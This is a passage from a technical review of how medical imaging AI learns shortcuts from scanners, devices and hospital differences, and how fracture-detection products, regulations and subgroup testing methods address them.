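The versions that followed the outline of the lungs are harder to interpret. A model trained on full images scored 0.86 for effusion when the lungs were missing and 0.47 when only the lungs remained. The model may have been detecting the fluid itself rather than using a shortcut, because the fluid lies between the lung and the chest wall and can stay in the picture when the outlined lung is removed. Its score rose to 0.91 when the researchers showed it everything inside the rectangle. The shape of the missing area can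 also reveal the shape of the lungs.

If the models had learned quirks of the Alicante hospital, they should do worse on images from other hospitals. On full X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, models trained without the rectangle scored between 0.52 and 0.58 for the five conditions. Those trained on full images did somewhat better, at 0.56 to 0.72. The first result is weaker evidence than it seems, because those models were tested on images that showed the lungs after training on images that didn't.

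The eye images gave a different result. Sourget and colleagues used 1,345 photographs of the retina to detect glaucoma, which doctors diagnose partly from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The AUROC was 0.58 or 0.44 with the disc hidden, depending on the shape of the mask, and 0.78 with only the disc visible. They cite earlier work by Hemelings and colleagues in which models did detect glaucoma without the disc, so the result may depend on the image collection.

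The AUROC of the model that used only the disc rose to 1.0 when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area for one diagnosis and not the other. The model was evidently responding to the size of the disc, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma. Hiding the rest of the image doesn't remove a confounder inside the part that remains.

Removing everything outside the lungs can also lower accuracy. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) compared original X-rays with versions masked tightly or loosely around the lungs. The original images gave the best average AUROC, 0.794. The masks may have removed shortcuts, useful evidence or both, and a test on images from the same collection can't distinguish between these possibilities.

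### Scanner noise

Covering part of an image doesn't remove clues about the scanner, because its noise and contrast affect the whole picture. Pedersen and colleagues report that about half of the X-rays in PadChest came from Philips machines and half from Imaging Dynamics machines, but 78 of the 82 pneumothoraces in the test set were on Philips images. A model could therefore use the scanner as a clue to pneumothorax.

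A model that flagged every Philips image and nothing else would therefore have a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 51%. The AUROC of a model with only two possible outputs is the average of these, so this model could reach 0.73 without any information about the lungs.

The classifier that Pedersen and colleagues trained on MedCLIP's features scored 0.875 overall, but only 0.80 among Philips images and 0.85 among the others. The overall score can exceed both because it includes pairs of images from different machines, which the classifier ranked better. A scanner shortcut would produce this pattern, but the result doesn't prove there was one, because the test had few pneumothoraces and only four of them were on Imaging Dynamics images.

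The Imaging Dynamics images also have an R marker in the corner. Covering it would remove one clue to the manufacturer but leave the noise. Excluding patients with chest drains or pacemakers wouldn't change the noise either.

Newer foundation models also encode such differences. *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning* (2026) tested whether CT models' internal features could be used to retrieve scans with similar findings. All the models performed near chance. The paper attributes this to factors such as the scanner, its settings and the part of the body in view, which can make scans of patients with different diseases look similar to the model.

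However, *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that the presence of this information does not prove that a model uses it for diagnosis. The review also warns against forcing models to ignore the scanner or hospital. A scanner may be associated with how ill the patients are or how clearly a lesion shows, so removing all trace of it could discard useful information along with the shortcut.

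### Matching and reweighting

Matching breaks the association between a confounder and the diagnosis without altering any image. It works for any confounder the hospital has recorded, whether or not it is visible in the image. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, applied it to patients' medical histories. They trained a program to predict the findings of a future chest X-ray from notes about earlier hospital stays. They then paired patients with and without a disease whose notes gave nearly the same predicted probability of it. The chest X-ray models did substantially worse on these pairs than on the full test set.

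Wang and colleagues also tried reweighting the test set, which keeps every patient. The weight is

*w* = P(*y*)/P(*y* | *c*)

where *y* is the diagnosis and *c* is the probability based on the patient's history. Suppose that 10% of all patients have pneumonia, but 40% of those with a certain history do. Each patient with that history and pneumonia gets a weight of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and each one without pneumonia gets 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. After weighting, 10% of that group has pneumonia, as in the whole population, so the history no longer predicts the disease. Performance fell here too, but by less.

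The difference between the two methods is a reason for caution. Matching discards most of the low-risk healthy patients and keeps those who resemble the sick. Their X-rays may be harder to classify, even for a model that uses no shortcut, because they show old disease or frailty. Wang and colleagues say they cannot rule this out. Harder images may also explain part of the drop in the hip-fracture study, although a fall to chance is hard to attribute to this alone.

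Matching can discard most of the training data. Badgeley and colleagues' matched test set used 411 of 5,970 images, and matching their training set the same way would have kept only about 1,100 of 17,587. Reweighting is more practical, but it can give a few patients a lot of influence. In the PadChest training set, 219 pneumothoraces were on Philips images and 29 on Imaging Dynamics images. The same formula would give each of the 29 a weight of about 4.3 and each of the 219 about 0.6, so any mislabelled images among the 29 would matter much more.

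Both methods also need records of the confounder. Badgeley and colleagues note that the largest public collections did not include details of the scanner or hospital routine. A recorded variable can also be a proxy for another. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) describes a model that predicted patients' insurance type from chest X-rays with an AUROC of 0.70, and heatmaps suggested that the model was using signs of age.

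### Images from more hospitals

Collecting images from several hospitals can help with unrecorded differences between them, since a quirk of one scanner is less likely to predict disease everywhere. In *CheXclusion*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained models on three American chest X-ray collections, separately and together. Training on the combined data gave the smallest differences in sensitivity between groups of patients, such as men and women. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how much the models relied on scanner differences.

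Adding hospitals to the training data can also create a new shortcut. If one hospital supplies mostly sick patients and another mostly healthy ones, a model can lower its loss by recognising the hospital. Badgeley and colleagues found this in earlier work on images from several sites. Developers should therefore include both sick and healthy patients from every hospital, in similar proportions where possible, or reweight the data.

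Even a model that ranks patients well at a new hospital may need a new threshold. When Chapagai and colleagues moved their DenseNet from the NIH to Stanford, its sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42% to under 1%, although its AUROC for that finding stayed above 0.82. A hospital could use a sample of labelled local images to choose a better threshold, but removing markers or devices from the images would not necessarily correct the problem.

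Covering side markers is a sensible default because it takes little effort and hides almost no anatomy. Cropping to the joint, as Gale and colleagues did, removes most markers and preserves fine detail. Neither step justifies excluding patients with implants or casts to remove confounders. The back-pain study by Park and colleagues excluded every foreign body, yet its model still seems to have learned signs of age. A developer with limited time would usually gain more by recording the scanner, department and reason for each examination, and matching healthy patients to sick ones on these factors.

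## Fracture-detection products and the rules on their data

A company that sells a fracture detector has to state which patients and images the detector is for. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews this statement, known as the indications for use, along with the company's test results. Most of the products described here went through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA then publishes a summary of the evidence.

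The indications for use for products from Imagen Technologies, Gleamer, AZmed and Milvue set limits by body part, X-ray view and the patient's age. None of them excludes casts, metal implants or follow-up visits. A user manual can add restrictions, but a hospital that followed only the indications could run the software on an X-ray of a wrist in a cast.

### Accuracy after surgery

The oldest and most detailed results for treated patients come from OsteoDetect, which Imagen designed to find fractures of the radius near the wrist in adults. *OsteoDetect*, the consultancy Innolitics' copy of the FDA's 2018 decision summary, describes a test on 1,000 X-rays from one site, sampled at random from a database of consecutive images. Of the 1,000 X-rays, 33.4% showed wrists after surgery. Three hand surgeons decided by majority which images showed a fracture.

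| View | After surgery | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal | No | 90.4% | 93.4% |
| Frontal | Yes | 92.0% | 77.9% |
| Side | No | 94.0% | 95.1% |
| Side | Yes | 92.1% | 75.0% |

Sensitivity hardly changed, but false alarms on unbroken wrists were three to five times as common after surgery. According to the summary, surgery had no statistically significant effect on performance. That is hard to reconcile with the specificity figures, whose 90% confidence intervals with and without surgery don't overlap in either view.

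The predictive values in the summary imply that just over half of the postoperative images showed a fracture, compared with about a fifth of the others. They also imply that postoperative images produced more than half of the false alarms. A network would produce this pattern if it treated metal as a sign of a fracture, or if it mistook a healed break or an old screw hole for a new fracture. If Imagen had left these images out of the test, specificity would have been about 94% instead of 90%.

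Imagen also checked whether casts affected accuracy and found no significant effect, but the summary gives no sensitivity or specificity for wrists in casts. In a separate study, 24 clinicians read 200 cases with and without the software, which raised their AUROC from 0.840 to 0.889. They improved both with and without casts and surgery, but the figures for these groups are not published either. The software therefore helped doctors with these patients, but it could still raise many false alarms that they overrule.

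Later summaries contain less about treated patients. Imagen's next product, FractureDetect, covers 12 parts of the body and had an AUROC of 0.982 on 11,970 X-rays. Its 2020 summary, also on Innolitics' site, lists image brightness and the make of X-ray machine as possible confounders but has no results for casts or surgery.

AZmed then used FractureDetect as the comparison product for its own detector, Rayvolve. Innolitics' *Rayvolve*, a copy of the 2022 file, gives an AUROC of 0.961 for 547 "complex & uncommon" images and 0.996 for the other 2,079. When comparing images with and without fractures, the software therefore misranked about ten times the share of pairs in the complex group. AZmed does not define "complex & uncommon", so the group could contain implants and casts or only rare types of fracture.

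The FDA's 2023 summary for Gleamer's BoneView lists weight-bearing bones and the make of machine as the confounders tested. The FDA (2025) cleared Milvue's TechCare Trauma by comparison with BoneView. TechCare Trauma has separate results for displaced and non-displaced fractures but none for casts or metal. Milvue describes it as suitable for patients of the listed ages "regardless of their condition", which is a broad claim without results for casts or metal.

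A public summary is much shorter than the company's full submission, so the FDA may have seen subgroup results that buyers can't see. The same gap exists in mammography, where companies don't report results for women with implants.

### When an unsuitable image reaches the software

Software can reject an unsuitable image, flag it or read it as usual. OsteoDetect, made by Imagen, has a filter that checks properties such as the patient's age, the type of image and the body part before the network analyses the image. Imagen applied the same exclusions to its test images, so the published accuracy applies only to images that pass the filter. The filter relies partly on information stored in the image file, and Imagen warns that performance may be worse if that information is wrong.

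BoneView and TechCare Trauma can flag images that fall outside their intended use. BoneView returns "NOT AVAILABLE" if it identifies the images as outside its indications, and it can print a caution below an individual image. TechCare Trauma returns "NOT PROCESSED" if every image in an examination is out of scope. If only some are, it gives an overall result with an asterisk. A doctor who overlooks the asterisk after "NOT SUSPECTED" could assume that the software checked every image.

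AZmed's documents show that its software, Rayvolve, can also give an unsuitable image an ordinary reading. The version that the FDA (2026) cleared in May downloads only X-rays of certain types and body parts. Even so, AZmed tells doctors to rely on their own diagnosis if Rayvolve detects an abnormality in a body part outside its indications, so the company evidently expects some of these images to get past the filter.

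None of the summaries lists a cast or an implant as a reason to reject or flag an image. An X-ray of an adult wrist in plaster shows a supported body part, usually in a supported view, so the software would probably read it as usual. A "NO FRACT" result from BoneView would then look the same as it does for a wrist without a cast.

A company could add a check for this, since networks recognise casts and metal almost perfectly. Gleamer's spine-measuring program already withholds uncertain results.

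### Tests in routine care

Morton's *AI fracture detection tools tested head-to-head* describes a 2025 comparison by Ina Luiken and colleagues in Munich. They ran three products, including RBfracture from the Danish company Radiobotics, on X-rays of 22 body parts from 1,037 adults and compared the results with radiology reports or CT.

| Product | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
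| Rayvolve | 79.5% | 90.3% | 0.849 |
| BoneView | 75.6% | 92.3% | 0.840 |
| RBfracture | 60.9% | 93.6% | 0.772 |

Each AUROC equals the average of the sensitivity and specificity, so the researchers probably calculated it from yes-or-no answers. The companies' own AUROCs come from continuous scores and will usually be higher, so sensitivity and specificity are fairer to compare. In Gleamer's test on adults, BoneView's stricter threshold gave 84.1% sensitivity and 93.2% specificity. In Munich, BoneView's sensitivity was lower at nearly the same specificity. Rayvolve's sensitivity was 98.8% in AZmed's 2022 test, about 19 percentage points higher than in Munich, but AZmed counted individual X-rays and may have tested a different version.

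Older fractures probably explain part of the difference. In Munich, 29.6% of patients had a fracture but only 13.7% had an acute one, so more than half of those with fractures had only older ones. The three products' AUROCs for acute fractures were between 0.848 and 0.878, so RBfracture did much better on these than on fractures in general. If its specificity stayed at 93.6%, it detected at least 76% of the acute fractures and no more than about half of the others. Missing a known, healing fracture may do little harm in an emergency department, but software that misses such fractures would be a poor choice for a follow-up clinic.

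All three products did worse on complicated injuries. For multiple fractures, which 6.7% of the patients had, the AUROCs ranged from 0.642 to 0.734. For dislocations, Rayvolve scored 0.619 and BoneView 0.545. If Rayvolve's specificity for dislocations was 98%, for example, its score would mean it found only 26% of them.

AZmed reported much better results to the FDA in 2026. Sensitivity for dislocated shoulders, elbows and fingers was 96% to 97%, and specificity was 85% to 88%. Averaging sensitivity and specificity, as in the Munich study, would give about 0.91 to 0.93. AZmed may have improved the software in the meantime, but its test images were also unusual, because more than a third of the images for each joint showed a dislocation.

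Some of the Munich patients had metal holding a fracture together, and Luiken and colleagues describe Rayvolve's sensitivity in this group as high. Morton gives no figures for the group and does not mention casts.

RBfracture did better in a larger study by Huibert Ruitenbeek and colleagues. AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* (2026) reports sensitivity of 80% to 86% and specificity of 93% to 96% at hospitals in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands. The study included 500 consecutive patients from each hospital, all aged 21 or older with a suspected arm or leg fracture. Using the software raised the sensitivity of 12 clinicians by 11 percentage points, with no significant change in specificity.

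AuntMinnie's account has no information on casts or metal. Consecutive patients with a suspected fracture would probably include some with old implants but few attending for follow-up. This may be why RBfracture's sensitivity was about 20 points or more above its Munich result.

Overall sensitivity did not differ significantly between the three hospitals, but at one of them the software found only 75% of wrist, hand and finger fractures, compared with 91% and 94% at the other two.

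### The American rule on test data

The FDA's regulation for fracture-detection software, 21 CFR 892.2090, requires test data to be "representative of the typical patient population". Companies may add extra cases only to get enough from important groups, such as those defined by a confounder or another disease. The product's labelling must warn of situations in which the software may fail and summarise how performance varies with relevant confounders. The regulation gives medical history as an example of a confounder.

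These requirements apply to test data. The regulation does not specify which images companies must train on, so a company can train on filtered images as long as it tests the product on typical patients.

The regulation doesn't mention casts or implants, so which confounders are relevant is open to argument. Earlier surgery is part of a patient's medical history, and Imagen's results show that it can matter a great deal. Not testing a fracture detector for the same bones on patients who have had surgery would be hard to justify.

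In January 2025, the FDA also published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which, unlike the regulation, does not bind companies. It recommends test data that reflect the intended patients, with separate results for relevant subgroups.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires training and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, given the system's intended purpose. Developers must also look for gaps in the data and for biases that could affect people's health.

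A broken wrist labelled "normal" is an error, but a cast is not one in any ordinary sense, because the image correctly shows the patient. The requirement is therefore a reason to check labels carefully, especially for healing fractures, but not to remove images with metal or plaster.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act does not yet apply to fracture detectors. Cooley (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for high-risk AI in products covered by section A of the Act's Annex I will now apply from 2 August 2028. The original Act lists medical devices in that section and treats AI in them as high-risk if the device needs an outside body's approval, as most diagnostic software does.

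The duties therefore apply to fracture detectors from 2 August 2028, provided medical devices remain in section A. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) also lists a new relief mechanism for particular sectors, which could change how the duties apply to medical devices.

If a product is already on sale when the Act's duties begin, they apply to it only if the company later makes significant changes to its design. A company could therefore train a detector on filtered images now and keep selling it after 2028 without meeting Article 10.

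The amendments may also make it easier to check whether software is less accurate for some groups of patients. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that they extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain biases. This could help a developer who needs health records to identify patients with implants, if regulators count poor accuracy in this group as one of those biases.

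### Whether a narrow purpose justifies filtered data

Under both American and European rules, whether data are suitable depends on the product's intended use. A company could therefore argue that a detector sold only for new injuries needs data only from patients with new injuries. This is a good argument if the company states that limit, because adding thousands of images with casts to the test set would make it less representative of the patients the product is for.

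The indications described above are much broader. A product for "adult wrists" covers wrists with plates unless the company says otherwise. A third of OsteoDetect's test images were taken after surgery, although Imagen gave its target population as adults with a suspected fracture, which might seem to exclude follow-up patients.

Others could argue that companies must include any patients whose images the software will foreseeably receive. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and EU medical device law already requires this of manufacturers. Misuse is easy to foresee because BoneView and TechCare Trauma receive images automatically from the hospital's systems. If a hospital sends them every wrist X-ray, the software could be used on a wrist in a cast without anyone deciding to do so.

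However, a duty to assess a risk does not specify how to reduce it. A company could train its software on images with casts, build a filter that rejects them, or warn doctors not to rely on its results for them. A warning alone is the weakest option because the software will already have produced an answer by the time a doctor sees the image. The company can choose between these options only after testing how its software handles such images.

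Companies can defend filtering the training data more easily than filtering the test data. Article 10 may narrow that difference in Europe because it will require training data to be representative too, but only for the company's stated purpose. A company that wants to exclude casts and implants from both datasets should write the exclusion into its indications and make the software enforce it. This would have a commercial cost, because hospitals could use the product on fewer of their X-rays.

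## How to test a model on mixed clinical images

Patients with implants or casts can be too few to change a model's overall score much. Suppose that a mammography model has a specificity of 0.90 in the 97% of healthy women without implants and 0.50 in the 3% with them. Its overall specificity is then 0.97 × 0.90 + 0.03 × 0.50 = 0.888. In a test on 1,000 healthy women, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.87 to 0.91, so the overall result could not distinguish this model from one with a specificity of 0.90 in everyone. Reporting the 30 women with implants separately would reveal the problem, because the interval for this group, 0.32 to 0.68, is wide but well below 0.90.

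An average over several diagnoses can hide a complete failure on one of them. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) tested models that answer written questions about an image. They asked 6,048 yes-or-no questions about seven findings on chest X-rays, and "yes" was correct for half. MedGemma-4B had the best overall accuracy, 70%, but found only 38% of the 432 pneumothoraces. It found 95% of the cases of atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue), but also wrongly reported it in 68% of the images without it. Two weaker models, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, found none of the pneumothoraces, and none of the 432 in a second collection where radiologists had outlined each one.

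### The test, step by step

Researchers should start with consecutive cases, meaning every examination of the relevant type that a hospital performed over a set period. The cases should come from a hospital that supplied no training images. Hand-picked cases can make a model look more accurate than it is. In reader studies, radiologists read cases that researchers have assembled. According to *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, AI had an AUROC of 0.87 on mammograms in these studies, compared with 0.81 for radiologists. On consecutive screening examinations, AI only matched the radiologists' original readings. Case selection may not explain the whole difference between these results, since radiologists may also read less carefully in an experiment than at work.

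All of a patient's images, from every visit, belong together in either the training set or the test set. The Graz wrist collection has more than three images per patient. If developers put a random 15% of its images in the test set, then for a test image from a patient with three images, there would be a 98% chance that the training set contains another image of the same patient. The network could then score well by recognising a particular wrist or cast.

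The next step is to label the test images for foreign objects and other diseases. The labelers should not see the model's output, because they might search harder for an implant in images that the model got wrong. Very accurate detectors exist for casts and implants and can find most of them, but a person should check the flagged images and a random sample of the rest. It also helps to record whether the object covers the place where the disease would appear. If accuracy drops only in images where it does, hidden anatomy is the likely cause.

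Researchers should then choose the threshold on separate validation images and keep it unchanged. Choosing it on the test images overstates how well the model will perform in use. Reporting AUROC does not replace this step. On the pneumothorax questions, HuatuoGPT-Vision's internal scores had an AUROC of 0.64, which is above chance, yet it answered "no" to all 864. MedGemma-4B had an AUROC of 0.80 but missed most of the cases.

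Finally, researchers report sensitivity and specificity for every labelled subgroup at that one threshold, with a confidence interval for each. The intervals have to account for repeated images of the same patient. In one common method, the bootstrap, software draws patients at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until it has as many patients as the original set. It then recalculates the score, repeats the process perhaps 2,000 times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. If it drew images instead of patients, four nearly identical views of one breast would count as four independent results, and the interval could be half as wide as it should be. Researchers can then match patients, as in the hip-fracture study, to check for confounders such as the scanner.

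### How many patients a subgroup needs

To estimate a proportion *p* to within a margin *d*, researchers need roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

patients. For a sensitivity of 0.80 and a margin of 10 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.16/0.01, or about 62 patients with the disease.

Finding 62 women who have both implants and breast cancer takes a very large study. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, gives detection rates between 5.1 and 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens in recent Swedish, German and Danish studies. If the rate is 6 per 1,000, 3% of women have implants, and cancer is equally common in women with and without them, researchers would need 62/(0.03 × 0.006), or about 344,000 consecutive screens. At the 0.27% implant rate in the Scottish data, they would need 3.8 million. Britain's EDITH trial, with 660,000 women, would include about 119 cancers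 in women with implants at the higher implant rate and only 11 at the lower one. Researchers must also follow the women long enough to count the cancers that screening missed.

Specificity is much easier to measure. Estimating a specificity of 0.80 to within 10 points again takes 62 women, but they only need to be healthy women with implants, and about 2,100 screens would include that many. A test far too small to measure missed cancers in this group can therefore still measure false alarms, so researchers have little excuse for leaving them out.

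### Enriched samples

Instead of waiting for 344,000 screens, researchers can search archives for women with implants and cancer and add their images to the test. This enriched sampling doesn't change sensitivity or specificity if the researchers choose at random among the diseased patients and among the healthy ones. If they take cases from a teaching collection, the measured sensitivity will probably be too high, because teachers tend to save clear examples.

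The share of flags that are correct, known as the positive predictive value, does change. For sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and prevalence *π*, it is

*sπ* / [*sπ* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *π*)]

For their second test, Kale and Bajwa drew equal numbers of X-rays with and without a pneumothorax from a collection in which 22.2% show one. The best model, Lingshu-7B, flagged 86% of the diseased images and 25% of the healthy ones, so 77.5% of its flags were correct. At the collection's original prevalence, only about 50% would have been correct. The difference is far greater in screening. If half the women screened had cancer, a model with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 would be right in 89% of its flags, but if 6 in 1,000 did, it would be right in fewer than 5%.

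Adding patients with implants also distorts the overall score. If women with implants made up half of the healthy women in the opening example, overall specificity would be 0.70 instead of 0.888. Researchers can correct for this by weighting each woman by the inverse of her chance of selection. If researchers included every woman with implants but only one in ten of the others, each of the others would count ten times.

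### Finding the subgroups

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find groups of patients for whom a model fails. One is to decide on the groups in advance and label them. Doing this for a hip-fracture detector with an overall sensitivity of 98% showed that its sensitivity was 90% for subtle fractures and 91% for a less common type near the top of the thigh bone. Labelling in advance suits known objects such as casts, and a professional body could draw up a standard list. But it can't reveal problems that aren't on the list, and any list goes out of date as new implants and treatments appear.

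Another way is to have a doctor look through the model's errors for a pattern, which is how the radiologist in the 2019 audit noticed the missing chest drains. This takes less work than labelling every image and can reveal patterns nobody expected. But the doctor can only find patterns they recognise, and a rare group may contribute only one or two errors. The doctor also needs to look at the correct answers. If 30% of a wrist model's false alarms show a cast, that suggests a problem with casts only if they are less common among the healthy wrists it passed correctly.

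Clustering uses software to search for groups of images on which a network does badly. Just before a network gives its answer, it reduces the image to a list of numbers, and images it treats alike have similar lists. The k-means method places a few centres among these lists, assigns each image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Researchers then compare the groups' error rates. The method needs no labels for objects, but a person still has to work out what the images in a group with a high error rate have in common. It can also separate only images that the network represents differently, which may be why it found the chest drains but not the metal or joint wear in MURA.

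Newer versions of clustering use more than the image. In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) added radiology reports and details from the image file, such as the view. To test the method, they trained pneumothorax classifiers on data in which support devices usually appeared with healthy lungs, so they knew which patients the classifiers would fail on. These patients accounted for 47% of all the classifiers' errors. They accounted for 57% of the ten images that best represented a cluster when the software used images alone, and 64% when it also used the file details. The words that distinguished the reports for the failing cases included "tube" and "line", which would have pointed an auditor to the cause.

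These figures are somewhat optimistic. The software produced up to five clusters per run, and Liu and colleagues scored the one that best matched the known answer, which an auditor without the answer couldn't do. They also made the affected group 20% of every test set, far more than the share of women with implants. When the cause was wrong labels instead of a device, only three of the seven combinations of data did better than looking at all the errors.

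Some failures may have no recorded or visible cause. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) groups X-rays by their texture. All three researchers work at AZmed, which makes the fracture detector Rayvolve. Their software splits each image into patterns from coarse to fine and measures the strength of each. The resulting curve depends on the image's sharpness, noise and processing, and the software groups images whose curves have similar shapes.

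Halimi and colleagues trained a network on Stanford images and tested it on NIH images. For fluid around the lungs, the AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.86 in every group defined by age, sex or view, but 0.645 in the worst texture group. An audit based only on age, sex and view would have missed this. However, that texture group combined images from every cluster with fewer than ten images, and in two of nine comparisons across diseases and hospitals, the combined group scored better than average. The researchers could not explain the differences by image appearance or patient characteristics alone, so a hospital could flag such images but could not tell doctors which patients to worry about.

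A search through many groups will also find some in which the model seems to perform poorly just by chance. Suppose a model has a specificity of 0.90 for all patients, and researchers divide 1,000 healthy patients into 20 random groups of 50. The lowest specificity in any group will typically be about 0.82. Researchers should therefore use one set of patients to look for groups in which the model fails, and another to measure the failure.

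### Adding and removing objects

If a model relies on a chest drain, removing the drain from the image without changing the lungs should change its answer. Hospitals rarely have pairs of images that differ only in this way, so researchers make them with image-editing software. Images of real patients, grouped by disease and object as in the four-group test for chest drains, are better evidence, but there are often too few of them. For *RadEdit* (2023), Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues had only 16 real test images that showed a drain without a pneumothorax. They made 628 more by erasing the pneumothorax from other X-rays and keeping the drain.

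The editor is a diffusion model, a network that has learned to turn random noise into a realistic X-ray in small steps. It adds noise to a patient's image and then removes it. A written description of a normal chest guides the result inside an outline of the pneumothorax, while the software restores the original image inside an outline of the drain after every step. The rest of the picture can change slightly, which avoids a visible seam. A second program then discards edits that don't match the request.

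A classifier trained on images in which drains nearly always accompanied a pneumothorax was 93% accurate on the ordinary test set and 18% accurate on the edited images. None of the edited images should have shown a pneumothorax, so the classifier raised a false alarm on 82% of them. A second classifier, which had also learned to outline the pneumothorax and the drain, was 94% accurate on the ordinary test set and 82% accurate on the edited images. If faults in the editing had caused most of the first classifier's false alarms, the second should have done badly too. Its 12-point drop may mean that it relied slightly on drains, or that the editor left traces of the pneumothorax. The ordinary test set also contained diseased patients, so the two accuracies don't measure quite the same thing.

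Pérez-García and colleagues also added pacemakers to healthy chest X-rays. Overlap with the correct lung outline fell from 0.97 to 0.85 for a network trained mostly on healthy people, and from 0.96 to 0.87 for one trained on more varied patients. The lungs had not moved, so the original outlines were still correct. Correct outlines would have been much harder to establish for real patients with pacemakers.

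A newer image editor can show how strongly a model depends on a shortcut. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers for fluid around the lungs on ten versions of a dataset, in which the direction of the X-ray beam (front to back or back to front) predicted the disease more and more strongly. They then edited each test image to look as if the beam had come from the other direction. As the link between direction and disease strengthened, the share of predictions changed by this edit rose from 11% to 47%, while the AUROC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. The real test images had the same bias as the training images, so the AUROC did little to reveal the shortcut. Flipping the images or slightly changing their brightness had no such effect, which suggests that the classifiers were responding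 to the view and not to editing in general.

The main danger is that the image editor changes more than it was asked to. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) warns that an edit can follow the instruction and still alter another finding or move a support device. In *RoentMod* (2025), Cooke, Jung and colleagues added diseases to chest X-rays and asked two radiologists to check 800 of the results. The images looked realistic in 93% of cases, but for most diseases, 35% to 50% of the edits also showed an enlarged heart that nobody had requested. Cooke and colleagues found that adding one disease raised diagnostic models' scores for others, which they attribute to shortcuts, but some of the models may have detected the enlarged heart.

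An edit can also fail, in which case an unchanged answer is not evidence that the model ignores the edited feature. When Xing and colleagues added or removed support devices, a separate classifier judged the edit successful in only 73% of cases. For fluid around the lungs, the success rate on the same images ranged from 32% to 47%, depending on which of six classifiers judged them.

Researchers can guard against some of these errors by passing each image through the editor without requesting a change. If the model's diagnosis changes anyway, the editor caused it. Radiologists should also check a sample of edited images mixed with real ones, a step Cooke and colleagues did not include. If a developer trained the model on edited images, researchers should test it with a different editor, as Xing and colleagues did, because the model may have learned to handle the first editor's artifacts.

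### Models that decline cases

Some programs, such as Gleamer's spine software, withhold an answer when their confidence is low. Accuracy then covers only the images the program accepted, so researchers have to report it with coverage, the share of images accepted. They need both figures for each subgroup, as these invented counts show.

| | Patients | Accepted | Correct among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
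| No implant | 970 | 935 (96%) | 888 (95%) |
| Implant | 30 | 5 (17%) | 4 (80%) |
| All | 1,000 | 940 (94%) | 892 (95%) |

The bottom row describes a program that is 95% accurate and accepts 94% of patients, but hardly works for patients with implants. That may be safe if a doctor reads the other 25 images, but a hospital with many such patients should know this before buying the program.

Letting a model decline uncertain cases does not necessarily protect the patients it serves worst. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets, including chest X-rays in which support devices often accompanied fluid around the lungs. As the models declined more cases, average accuracy on the rest rose in every dataset. Accuracy in the worst group rose more slowly, fluctuated, or, in a set of portrait photographs,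 fell. A model that relies on a shortcut can be confident and wrong about patients who don't fit the pattern, so it declines other patients first. When Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate in every group, declining cases helped all the groups.

In an extreme case from Kale and Bajwa's results, Qwen2.5-VL's answers about pneumothorax had an average confidence of 98%, but only half were right. Rejecting low-confidence answers would have let most of the mistakes through.

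One score at one setting is therefore not enough. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) provides a better example of reporting, with curves showing how the AUROC for each group of skin-lesion patients changes with coverage. Developers still have to choose one setting for clinical use, and *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends choosing it only after testing at outside hospitals and reporting results separately for different kinds of patients.

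Doctors read the cases the model declines, so researchers should also measure how the model and doctors perform together. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a Dutch study by Sarah Verboom and colleagues that did this with 41,469 mammograms from 15,522 women. The software decided whether to recall a woman only when its confidence was high, and two radiologists read the rest. According to *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy*, 61.9% of examinations still went to radiologists, and the combined system detected cancers and recalled women at rates similar to those of ordinary double reading. If 3% of the study's 366 cancers were in women with implants, there would be about 11 such cases, too few to show whether the software's confidence was justified for those women.
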